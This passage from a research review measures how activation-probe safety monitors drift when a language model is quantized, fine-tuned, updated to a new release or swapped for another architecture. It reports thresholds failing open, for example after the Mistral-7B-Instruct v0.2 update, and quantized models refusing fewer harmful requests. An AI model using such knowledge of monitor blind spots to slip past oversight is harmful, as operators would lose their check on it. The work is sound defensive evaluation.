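| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

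At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. Going from fp32 to bf16 changed 0.117% of them, and going from fp32 to fp16 changed 0.012%. Changing only the batch size had a similar effect in bf16 (0.143%) and fp16 (0.018%), but in fp32 it changed none of the 201,960 verdicts across all four token positions. Fp16 changed fewer verdicts than bf16, as expected, because it stores three more binary digits of each number, which makes its rounding errors eight times smaller. Khatri found that activations were about eight times less noisy in fp16.

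Changing the batch size in bf16 moved Gemma-3-4B's activations by 0.49% of their length, slightly more than converting the model from fp32 to bf16 did (0.44%). A monitor on a bf16 model is therefore always exposed to noise of this size, even if nobody changes the model.

The noise doesn't favour one class over the other. At the twentieth generated token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Noise without a direction has to be large to change the FPR much. In the worked example, random noise with a tenth of the scores' standard deviation would raise the FPR from 1% to only 1.03%, and doubling the FPR would take noise of about half a standard deviation. A constant shift of only half that size would also double it.

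However, Khatri's probes separate two fairly easy classes at an ordinary decision boundary, unlike safety monitors at a 1% FPR. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they work at low FPRs on harder inputs. The TPR at a 1% FPR moved by at most 0.34 percentage points between runs, but again with a threshold fitted to each run. The batches were also small compared with those in production.

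Fp16 can also fail through overflow, which is more drastic than rounding error. It can't store numbers above 65,504, and the activations of Gemma-3-4B exceed this. At the three deeper layers that Khatri recorded, every hidden state in fp16 was "not a number" (NaN), which marks an invalid result. Under the usual floating-point rules, $s(x) \geq T$ is false when $s(x)$ is NaN, so a monitor that uses this test would never flag anything. The fault also ruins the model's output, so an operator should notice it quickly. The same model worked normally in bf16, which has a much wider range.

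### Why monitors of generated text are more exposed

A monitor that reads only the prompt gets the same input however the model is run, but the response can change, so a monitor that reads the response may get different input. To write each token, the model scores a vocabulary of around 100,000 candidates and, in Khatri's setup, picks the highest-scoring one. Two candidates are often nearly tied, so a tiny rounding error can change which one the model picks. If that happens, the two runs process different text from that token on.

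In bf16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of examples, and by the twentieth token the two runs had different tokens in 25%. In fp16 the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%, and in fp32 the text never changed. The same change in bf16 altered only 0.14% of the probes' classifications at the prompt, because the probes distinguish only two well-separated classes.

In the table above, the verdict at the twentieth token changed in 0.15% of the examples where the text had stayed the same and in 12.9% of those where it had diverged. The probes were about equally accurate on both groups, so the verdicts changed because the text was different, not because the probes misclassified it. Accuracy also fell later in the response, from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at the twentieth token on examples whose text did not change. This leaves more scores close to the boundary, where a small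 change can flip the verdict.

Average accuracy does not reflect most of these changes. At the twentieth token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because the newly correct verdicts nearly offset the newly wrong ones. A safety monitor may therefore block a conversation in one run and let it pass in another without any visible change in its error rates.

INT4 quantization probably makes responses diverge more often than a change of batch size does. In Varshney's simulation, rounding to INT4 changed the weights by about 11% of their size, compared with 0.6% for INT8. If a response monitor's FPR then changes, the new rate alone doesn't show whether the same text now gets different scores or the model now writes different answers to harmless prompts. Running the original model's stored responses through the quantized model isolates the change in scores.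 For everyday use, Khatri suggests decoding with software whose results don't depend on batch size, or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed way before applying the probe.

### How far quantization turns the refusal direction

Varshney measured how quantization changes the refusal direction, which, like Tsatsos's safety direction, is the difference between the average activations of two classes. Varshney computed it for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in 16-bit precision and for copies with simulated INT8 and INT4 weights, using 89 prompts per class. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity to the 16-bit direction was 0.9999 at INT8 and 0.9647 (an angle of about 15°) at INT4.

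A cosine of 0.9647 is low only if two estimates from an unchanged model usually agree more closely. Each estimate comes from a limited sample of prompts, so sampling error keeps the cosine below 1 even when the underlying direction is the same. Varshney calls the expected cosine between two such estimates the noise floor.

To derive it, suppose the two class means are a distance $\delta$ apart in $d$ dimensions and the activations in each class scatter around their mean with standard deviation $\sigma$ per dimension. We split $n$ prompts per class into two halves and estimate the direction from each half. Each estimate is the true difference plus an error with variance $4\sigma^2/n$ per dimension. The two errors are independent, so the dot product of the estimates is $\delta^2$ on average. The errors do add to each estimate's squared length, which is $\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n$ on average.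 Dividing one by the other gives

$$E[\cos] \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n} = \left(1 + \frac{4}{\kappa}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

The floor rises with more prompts or better-separated classes, and falls with more dimensions. In Varshney's model, $d$ is 1,536 and $\rho$ is 61.3 at the layer with the best separation. With 89 prompts per class, $\kappa$ is 218 and the floor is 0.982. In simulations with eleven settings, the formula was off by at most 0.0015.

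The INT4 cosine is below this floor, but quantization could have lowered it by making the estimates noisier, without turning the direction. Varshney therefore measured the floor inside the INT4 model by splitting its prompts in half 200 times. The estimates from the two halves had an average cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The observed 0.9647 is three standard deviations below that average, and Varshney requires only two, so the direction did turn. Varshney detected no movement at INT8, but the method can't detect a loss in cosine smaller than about 0.01.

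The floor also changes how to read earlier results. Chhabra and Khalili reported in 2025 that the refusal direction of Llama-2-7B after quantization has a cosine of 0.996 with the original, but according to Varshney they don't give the number of prompts used. For 512 prompts per class, Varshney puts the floor at either 0.992 or 0.997, depending on how the separation grows with model size. If the floor is 0.997, a cosine of 0.996 is no better than the agreement between two samples from one unchanged model.

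A turn of 15° has a modest effect on a monitor. By the cosine rule from the previous section, it reduces the separation between the classes by 3.5%, which would lower the TPR in the worked example from 75% to about 71%. However, the cosine does not measure changes in the FPR. The part of $D(x)$ that is the same for every prompt shifts both class means equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them. All scores can therefore shift, and the FPR can change greatly, even when the cosine is exactly 1.

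Varshney also reports the average size of the activations' component along the original direction, which is more relevant to thresholds. At INT4 it fell to 93% of its value before quantization, while at INT8 it was 101%. If the harmless scores in the worked example shrank towards their mean by the same 7%, the FPR would fall from 1% to 0.6%. The real effect depends on where a probe's harmless scores lie, so this only indicates that INT4 can change the scale of the scores enough to matter. These measurements also come from one small model and simulated quantization of the weights alone.

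### Other results at INT4

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that checks whether a model's safety training is intact. The scanner measures how many standard deviations separate the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the separation was 5.67 at 16-bit precision and 5.42 at INT4. This 4.4% drop was the largest among the three safety concepts Messenger tested.

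These figures come from 16 pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 16-bit value runs from 4.03 to 10.30. More importantly, the scanner computes a new direction for every model it examines, so the result suggests that a newly trained probe would work on the INT4 model. It doesn't show whether a probe and threshold from the 16-bit model would still work there.

*AASE* (2026), a framework of probes for harmful content, prompt injection and company policies, similarly reports in its summary that all three techniques lose little separation at INT4. Separation measures the distance between the classes and, like AUROC, stays the same when all scores shift by the same amount.

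*ProbeX*, a code repository without peer review that runs probes on live model servers, reports a less favourable result. It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. AWQ and GPTQ at INT4 did not notably harm the probes, and neither did FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. But crude rounding to INT4, which moves each weight to the nearest available level without offsetting the error, reduced the AUROC of a privacy probe by 0.23 at layer 20.

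A loss of that size would take Duan's median privacy probe from 0.85 to about 0.62, well below the cut-off for an operational failure. Duan saw no comparable loss in 840 cells, but none of them used crude rounding. An operator therefore can't judge whether a probe is safe from the number of bits alone. The quantization method and the task also matter, since the failure in *ProbeX* affected the fragile privacy probe and not the others.

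### A working monitor on a less safe model

A quantized model may be less safe than the original even if an operator has confirmed that the monitor's threshold works on it. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared output quality and refusals across 51 combinations of six models and several number formats. In nine of them, quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points.

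Seven of these nine were among the 11 models quantized to INT4 with AWQ or GPTQ. The most extreme was Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, whose refusals fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. The other two were models at about 2 and 3 bits in GGUF, a file format often used to run models on personal computers. None of the 22 GGUF models at 4 bits or more was among the nine, so the method seems to matter here too, as well as the number of bits. The sizes of the changes depend on how one counts refusals; by an AI judge's count, the largest were 57 points under AWQ and 51 under GPTQ.

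In every AWQ and GPTQ model, the refusal direction's cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.97, even where refusals had fallen most, so it could not be used to detect the loss. Shire and Kim describe a similar finding in the submission on pruning, where a frozen probe's AUROC did not indicate whether the compressed model still refused harmful requests. Apparently, a model can still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Kadadekar's models have at most about 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether larger models lose refusals to the same extent.

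If quantization makes the model refuse less often, harmful requests that the monitor misses are also more likely to get an answer. Suppose the monitor catches 40% of harmful requests and the model refuses 90% of the rest, so that 6% of harmful requests get an answer. If quantization reduces the model's refusal rate to 40%, 36% get an answer, even though the monitor's threshold, FPR and TPR are unchanged.

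## Fine-tuning the model or moving to its next release

Unlike quantization, fine-tuning is meant to change what a model does, and a new release usually involves a lot of fine-tuning. Shire and Kim directly tested whether a threshold carries over by keeping a probe and its 1% threshold unchanged across 16 public updates. In 11 of their 18 tests, the FPR at least doubled or fell by at least half. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

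### How the test works

Shire and Kim trained each probe and chose its layer and 1% threshold on the old model. They then ran the same prompts through the new model and scored them using the old probe, means, standard deviations and threshold. Both models in a pair have the same number of parameters and the same vector length. This excluded the move from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, because the vectors change length and the old probe no longer fits.

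Only a few calibration prompts determine T, so a single measurement could be misleading. Shire and Kim pooled the harmless calibration and test prompts, randomly split them again 1,000 times, and reset T on the old model each time. They also trained five probes per test, each on a different 80% of the training prompts. For every probe and split, they divided the FPR after the update by the FPR before it, using the same test prompts, and then averaged these ratios. A ratio of 2 means false alarms doubled.

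The prompts come from two public safety datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. Two of the 16 updates were run on both, which gives 18 results.

### From a base model to its successor

The first phase covers seven updates that start from a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Six lead to its instruct version, which is trained further to follow instructions, and the seventh leads to the next base version. T came from 1,000 harmless prompts and was tested on another 2,000.

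| Update | Dataset | FPR after ÷ before | TPR before → after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 → Instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | −0.0058 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 → Instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | −0.0039 |
| Gemma-2-9B → Instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | +0.0014 |
| Llama-3-8B → Instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 42.0% → 54.1% | +0.0048 |
| Llama-3-8B → Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6% → 79.8% | +0.0050 |
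| Llama-3.1-8B → Instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 41.1% → 53.5% | +0.0042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | +0.0040 |
| OLMo-2-7B → Instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 38.0% → 57.0% | +0.0043 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B | Aegis | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | −0.0002 |

The threshold failed closed in eight of the nine tests. Three of these failures are borderline, because the middle 95% of the random splits includes ratios below 2 for Llama-3-8B (on both datasets) and Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral's range on Aegis is 10.2 to 32.9, far above 2. The range is wide because a 1% FPR on 2,000 prompts is only about 20 flags.

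On Aegis, the Mistral update raised the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12%. If a service's traffic resembled the harmless prompts in Aegis, a million harmless prompts a day would produce 151,200 false alarms instead of 10,100. The ratio in the table is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it averages the ratios from individual splits, and a split with very few flags before the update has a very large ratio.

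Suppose this service also receives 1,000 harmful prompts a day. After the update, the monitor would catch 791 of them instead of 396, but the share of flags that are correct would fall from about one in 27 to one in 192. A second-stage classifier that checks every flagged exchange would have more than 14 times as many to check. Lowering T on the old model would have had much the same effect, so the higher TPR is not an improvement.

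Neither the choice of layer nor the use of a linear probe explains these failures. Shire and Kim repeated the measurement at every second layer. In each of the nine tests, the FPR at least tripled at some layer, and the largest rise was 54-fold. They also replaced the linear probe with a small one-hidden-layer neural network. Its FPR at least doubled in seven of the nine tests, and in all nine the factor by which its FPR changed was within a factor of 1.5 of the linear probe's.

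### Later releases and steps of post-training

The second phase is closer to what an operator with a deployed monitor would face. It covers nine updates: four new releases of instruct models and five steps in post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an instruct model. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. All nine tests use WildGuardMix, with 5,000 harmless prompts to set T and 6,000 for the test.

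| Update | FPR after ÷ before | TPR before → after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | −0.0043 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct → Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.25 | 77.3% → 83.9% | −0.0006 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct → Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | −0.0040 |
| Phi-3-mini → Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | −0.0010 |
| OLMo-2-7B: base → SFT | 5.87 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.0030 |
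| OLMo-2-7B: SFT → DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | +0.0004 |
| OLMo-2-7B: DPO → final | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.0000 |
| Tulu-3-8B: SFT → DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | −0.0007 |
| Tulu-3-8B: DPO → final | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | −0.0001 |

Here the threshold failed closed twice and failed open once. The failure from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, where it failed open, is the most worrying result in the study. The FPR fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. In the service with a million harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts a day, total flags would drop from about 10,700 to about 900, and missed harmful prompts would rise from 262 to 635. A looser FPR target of 5% would not have prevented this, because the FPR still fell to about a ninth of its old value.

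Smaller losses can occur without crossing either cut-off. After the Qwen update, the TPR fell by 4.6 percentage points while the FPR barely changed, which is the pattern that attenuation produces. The DPO step of Tulu-3 lowered the TPR by 4.7 points, while the FPR fell by about a fifth, well within the range that counts as unchanged.

The first post-training step seems to matter most. Moving OLMo-2 from base to SFT raised the FPR almost sixfold, while the four later steps changed it by 22% at most. *The base case*, an anonymous paper submitted to ACL Rolling Review in October 2026, found the same with other models, according to Shire and Kim. It trains probes on the base and post-trained checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, sets T for a 5% FPR and applies each probe unchanged to the other checkpoints. The rankings held but the thresholds drifted, and updating a post-trained model moved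 the threshold less than updating a base model. Shire and Kim also cite *Fighting the drift*, another anonymous submission from that month, which followed probes through the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between an old probe and a newly trained one appeared after the supervised stage.

In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, barely changed the model's activations. Models that had received only this training after the base stage had activations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Tsatsos therefore left the reinforcement-learning models out of the study, so there is no FPR for them.

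Version numbers are a poor guide to how far a threshold will move. Between base models, the step from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B more than tripled the FPR, while the step from Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2 multiplied it by only 1.01 at the chosen layer. From v0.2 to v0.3, the developer enlarged the Mistral base model's vocabulary but left its transformer layers unchanged, and Shire and Kim did not count this as an update.

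### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

An update can leave the overall FPR nearly unchanged and still cause many more false alarms on one kind of prompt. XSTest, a public test set, contains 250 safe prompts that use alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, Shire and Kim's monitor flagged these prompts 2.2 times as often, although its FPR on WildGuardMix rose by only 17%. After the Qwen update, it flagged them 2.4 times as often, while its overall FPR rose by only 3%. An operator whose calibration set is mostly everyday requests would miss this, and users with medical, legal or security questions would probably notice it first.

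Where the overall FPR rose a lot, the number of flagged XSTest prompts usually rose too. At a middle layer of Mistral-7B, the share of XSTest prompts flagged rose from 5.3% in the base model to 48.0% in the instruct model. From Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, where the threshold failed open, the number of flagged XSTest prompts fell to about a quarter of what it had been. The four later post-training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 raised it by 14% at most.

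Tsatsos found a similar increase with OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Probes trained on four base models flagged 29% to 42% of 1,319 such prompts on those models and 38% to 68% on the distilled successors. These rates are high partly because Tsatsos used the probe's default threshold of zero instead of setting one for a target FPR. At a score of zero, logistic regression assigns equal probability to harmful and harmless. With the base models, the same threshold flagged at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, so the false alarms were concentrated on prompts about sensitive subjects.

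### What the two phases leave open

Thresholds failed in eight of nine base-to-instruct updates and three of nine later ones, but the two phases also differ in several other ways, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | base | instruct or partly post-trained, except one base model |
| Input | raw prompt | chat template, except for the base model |
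| Tokens averaged | all | the user's message only |
| Data | mostly Aegis | WildGuardMix |
| Choice of updates | no surviving written rule | a rule fixed before any evaluation scores existed |

Shire and Kim say they can't attribute the difference between the two counts to the kind of update. The first phase also differs from typical deployment, where operators serve an instruct model with its chat template. Its results show that a threshold can fail on new weights, but eight in nine is probably not the failure rate to expect from the next release.

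In the second phase, both updates that failed closed changed the text around the user's message as well as the weights. Llama-3.1 adds a default system block, and OLMo-2 goes from raw text to a chat template. Of the six updates that left the input format unchanged, none failed closed and one failed open. Shire and Kim did not measure the effect of the template separately from the effect of the weights.

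Some releases also change the model's configuration. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 has a different constant for encoding token positions and drops a limit on how far back attention reaches. These changes might have contributed to the fall in the FPR. But the Mistral base model changed the same settings between v0.1 and v0.2, and its FPR at the chosen layer hardly moved. In seven of the 11 failures, all base-to-instruct updates from the first phase, neither the listed settings nor the input text changed, so new weights alone were enough to cause them.

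The direction of failure can depend on how the monitor pools tokens. When Shire and Kim used only the last position of the chat template instead of averaging over the user's message, the Llama and Qwen releases both failed open, causing too few flags. The same Llama release had caused too many flags with averaging. The SFT step of OLMo-2 stayed within the limits, and no update in the second phase failed closed. Shire and Kim also reselected the layer and the penalty on large weights for the last-position variant, which may account for part of the difference.

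All the models have at most 9 billion parameters and publicly available weights. Shire and Kim set the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores, so the ratios in the tables are more informative than the counts of failures. Only one update failed open, which is too few to estimate how common such failures are.

### More evidence on base and instruct models

The evidence on ranking includes larger models, since two of the base models that Tsatsos tested have 14 and 32 billion parameters. On OR-Bench, which the probes had not seen in training, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 when Tsatsos moved the probes to a distilled model and rose by 0.011 to 0.053 when he moved them to an instruct model. The gains are plausible because newly trained probes also separated harmful and safe prompts better on the successors than on the base models. Tsatsos used raw prompts throughout, as Shire and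 Kim did in their first phase, so these results don't show how the probes would perform with a chat template.

A probe that still ranks prompts well after an update may rank prompts from a different dataset poorly. The base-model probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest but only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. On the same model, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. An operator who changes the model and the test data at the same time can easily blame the update for a loss that the new data caused.

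Das and Fioretto applied probes for privacy violations from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruct version and found lower accuracy at most layers. For the same pair of models, the FPR of Shire and Kim's threshold for harmful prompts rose to 1.6 times its old value, the smallest rise in their first phase. The two results don't contradict each other, because the probes detect different things and accuracy and FPR are different measures.

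There is little sound evidence on probe transfer in the opposite direction, from an instruct model back to its base. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.72 for response probes moved from instruct models to base models. This figure can't be relied on, because Mitra added a note in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. *The base case* also moves probes between checkpoints in both directions, but Shire and Kim's description gives no separate figures for transfer back to a base model.

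### Fine-tuning under controlled conditions

A public release combines many changes, so Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one model, Mistral-7B v0.1. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They trained a separate adapter on each of three datasets: Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, which developers use for safety training. They tested the old probe and threshold on Aegis after 25, 100 and 400 training steps.

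The threshold error is the absolute value of ln(FPR / 1%), averaged over the layers, where 1% is the target FPR. FPRs of 2% and 0.5% both give an error of 0.69. The table compares the error after safety training with the error after the same number of steps on Alpaca, and also shows the change in TPR at the chosen layer.

| Steps | Error, HH-harmless ÷ Alpaca | Error, PKU-SafeRLHF ÷ Alpaca | TPR change, Alpaca | TPR change, HH-harmless | TPR change, PKU-SafeRLHF |
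|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.5 | 5.8 | +3.9 points | +37.5 points | +27.4 points |
| 100 | 7.0 | 5.6 | +3.4 points | +22.0 points | +10.5 points |
| 400 | 5.4 | 5.5 | +2.9 points | +21.3 points | +19.0 points |

After 25 steps, the average error was 0.45 for Alpaca, 2.34 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 2.61 for HH-harmless. The error is a logarithm, so these values mean that the FPR was off target by factors of about 1.6, 10 and 14. The Alpaca figure may be mostly noise, because with about ten calibration prompts above T and about 20 flags in the test set, random sampling alone gives an error of roughly 0.3 even if the model doesn't change.

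For all three datasets, the error was largest after only 25 training steps, although Shire and Kim had predicted that it would grow with more training. The harmless prompts' average hidden state had also moved furthest at that point. Even a short fine-tuning run may therefore be enough to affect a threshold. Each dataset had only one training run, so the pattern could look different with another random seed.

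Safety training does more damage than general training because it moves the hidden state further along the probe's weights, and only movement in that direction changes the score. In safety training on HH-harmless, the average harmless prompt moved 59 standard deviations after 25 steps, but almost perpendicular to the probe's direction (cosine 0.059), so the movement along that direction was about 59 × 0.059, or 3.5. In general training on Alpaca, the prompts moved 29 standard deviations with a cosine of −0.001, which leaves about −0.04. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training pushing harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. This fits their numbers, but they don't present it as a proven cause.

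Some of the HH-harmless training conversations contained prompts from the evaluation set, and after 400 steps the adapter had been trained on 763 of these prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF had no exact matches with the evaluation set, and its errors were nearly as large, so the contrast with Alpaca does not depend on the contaminated runs.

A general fine-tune can make a model less safe even if the monitor's threshold stays stable. Shire and Kim cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on ordinary datasets such as Alpaca can weaken a model's safety training. As with the quantized models above, the monitor may work as before while the model refuses fewer harmful requests.

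### When fine-tuning damages the ranking

Duan's fine-tuning results are worse in a different way, because AUROC itself fell. Duan trained LoRA adapters for general instructions, for safety and for rewriting text without personal data, and applied each to the two models used in the quantization tests. In the merged version, the adapter's weights are added to the model's own instead of being kept separate. QLoRA, which Duan used only for safety training, trains an adapter on top of a model already quantized to NF4.

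| Method | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.0381 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Merging made practically no difference. Only three of the 720 matched pairs differed in whether there was a big drop, so the damage came from the new weights rather than from how they were served. Duan describes QLoRA as the most damaging method, but the QLoRA row contains only safety adapters, while the LoRA rows average over three purposes. The purpose of the training may therefore explain part of the gap.

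The task mattered more than the method. Duan gives the rates by task for all updates combined, including quantized models. Because the quantized models had only 16 big drops and no operational failures, the rates for fine-tuning alone can be worked out to within a few percentage points.

| Task | Median AUROC before any update | Big drops after fine-tuning | AUROC below 0.70 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
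| Personal data | 0.85 | 82–86% | 43% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 50–54% | 6% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 31% | 6% |
| Unsafe requests versus safe ones that sound unsafe | 0.99 | 8–12% | 0% |

Probes for personal data were the weakest to begin with and deteriorated the most. Duan suggests that they depend on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad concept such as harm. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models directly on text with personal data. Safety training left the probes in the last row almost intact, although it targets the behaviour they monitor, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break its monitor. That row has the smallest test set, so its rate is the least certain.

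Monitors that read the response may degrade more than those that read the prompt. In a check of 12 cells, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Three safety adapters trained with different random seeds gave similar results, with median changes that differed by at most 0.024, so a single unusual training run doesn't explain the results.

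### Why the two studies disagree about AUROC

In Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs, the median change in AUROC was about −0.009, about a quarter of Duan's −0.037. Shire and Kim report that Bakker and Louizos found average losses of 0.051 to 0.097 for ordinary probes on Qwen2.5 models after short refusal training. The three studies used different models, prompts, tasks and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim say they can't tell which of these explains the different results.

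Differences in layer choice and pooling may explain why the studies disagree about the LoRA runs. Shire and Kim report AUROC at the layer where the probe worked best on the old model, while Duan includes six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106 after public updates, and by up to 0.157 when they used a weaker penalty on large weights. Duan's probes also use only the last token. When Shire and Kim did the same, AUROC fell by 0.048 after the SFT step of OLMo-2, whereas it rose by 0.003 with averaging. That comparison comes from a public update, not from the LoRA runs.

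Duan gives no FPR at a frozen threshold, so it is unknown how many of the probes that lost AUROC would also have flagged too much or too little. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested frozen probes after fine-tuning on a small number of examples. Across the models and layers tested, a probe's accuracy at its old threshold ranged from 50.0% (chance) to 84.8%. With the threshold re-set on harmless prompts, the range was 59.5% to 85.0%, so fine-tuning had evidently damaged some probes' ranking of prompts as well as shifting their threshold.

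## Moving a monitor to a different model architecture

Quantized and fine-tuned copies keep the original model's layers and vector length, so the old probe still produces a score on them. The probe usually can't score a model with a different architecture, such as Qwen instead of Llama. The operator then needs a new T and either a new probe or a representation that both models share.

### Why the old probe doesn't fit

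Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state has 4,096 entries and Qwen2.5-3B's has 2,048, so half the weights of a probe trained on the Llama model would have no corresponding entries in the Qwen model's hidden state.

A probe can fail on another model of the same width because each model develops its own coordinates during training. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which both have 32 layers and activation vectors with 4,096 entries. They trained probes on multiple-choice questions to predict either the model's answer or the correct one, then copied them to the same layer of the other model. The copied probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, no better than chance, compared with 0.966 on their original models. Individual results for the copied probes ranged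 from 0.695 down to 0.196, where the probe ranks most pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order.

Mitra reported that response probes from four model families have cosines below 0.02 with each other, but the evaluation errors mentioned earlier affect this result too. Even a correct figure would not be very informative, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.012, and two models with unrelated coordinates would give similar values even if both represented harm equally well.

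The best layer also differs between models. Messenger's scanner searches the layers between 40% and 80% of a model's depth for the one with the widest separation between harmful and harmless prompts. It chose layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 33 in Gemma-2-9B-it, at opposite ends of that range. Using the same relative depth in both models would therefore have missed the best layer in at least one, although 16 pairs of prompts are too few to locate it precisely.

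### What each option costs

Training a new probe takes the most work of the options. It requires labelled harmful and harmless examples, a search for the best layer and a new threshold T. Fitting the probe takes little compute. Most of the effort goes into collecting and labelling the examples, especially for a monitor that reads responses, because the new model's responses need new labels.

A learned adapter saves part of this work. ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector (Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025), combines one shared network with a small linear adapter for each language model. According to Bakker and Louizos, its developers pretrained the shared network on labelled activations from several models and datasets. To add a new model, the operator has to train only its adapter. Oozeer and colleagues instead learn a separate mapping for each pair of models, to transfer interventions that change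 a model's behaviour. For six models, that could mean 30 mappings (one in each direction for 15 pairs), compared with six adapters.

The option that requires the least compute is a representation that any model can produce without further training. Bakker and Louizos build one from anchors, a fixed list of example prompts that every model processes.

### How anchors work

The method compares each new input with the anchors and gives the probe only the results of these comparisons:

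1. Choose $k$ anchor prompts $a_1, \ldots, a_k$ from the training data and keep their order fixed. The safety experiments use 600.
2. Run each anchor through the source model. Take the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer and join these vectors into one long vector $g(a_i)$. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries.
3. Build the same kind of vector, $g(x)$, for the input $x$ and compute its angle to each anchor:

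$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

4. Train an ordinary linear probe on the $k$ angles, then freeze it.
5. Run the same anchors through the target model, compute the angles there and apply the frozen probe.

To monitor a response, Bakker and Louizos compute the angles for each of its tokens and average them. The operator only has to run the anchors through the target model once, without labels, and can store the results. The method uses all the layers, so the operator doesn't have to choose one, but it doesn't rescale them first, so the layers with the longest vectors influence the angles most.

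The following example uses three anchors. Vectors have two entries in the source model and three in the target model. The numbers are invented, and the new prompt is a request to write ransomware.

| Prompt | Source vector | Angle to new prompt | Target vector | Angle to new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1: How do I build a pipe bomb? | (1, 0) | 18.4° | (0, 3, 0) | 20.4° |
| Anchor 2: Translate this menu into French | (0, 1) | 71.6° | (0, 0, 3) | 71.8° |
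| Anchor 3: How do I kill a Python process? | (1, 1) | 26.6° | (0, 3, 3) | 27.9° |
| New prompt | (3, 1) | – | (1, 6, 2) | – |

An ordinary probe from the source model has two weights, so it can't process the target's three entries. An anchored probe has three weights on both models, one per anchor. Suppose they are −0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, so that a prompt scores higher when it is close to the pipe bomb question and far from the two harmless ones. The new prompt scores 4.4 on the source and 4.3 on the target. These scores are similar, but a threshold of 4.35 would flag the prompt only on the source.

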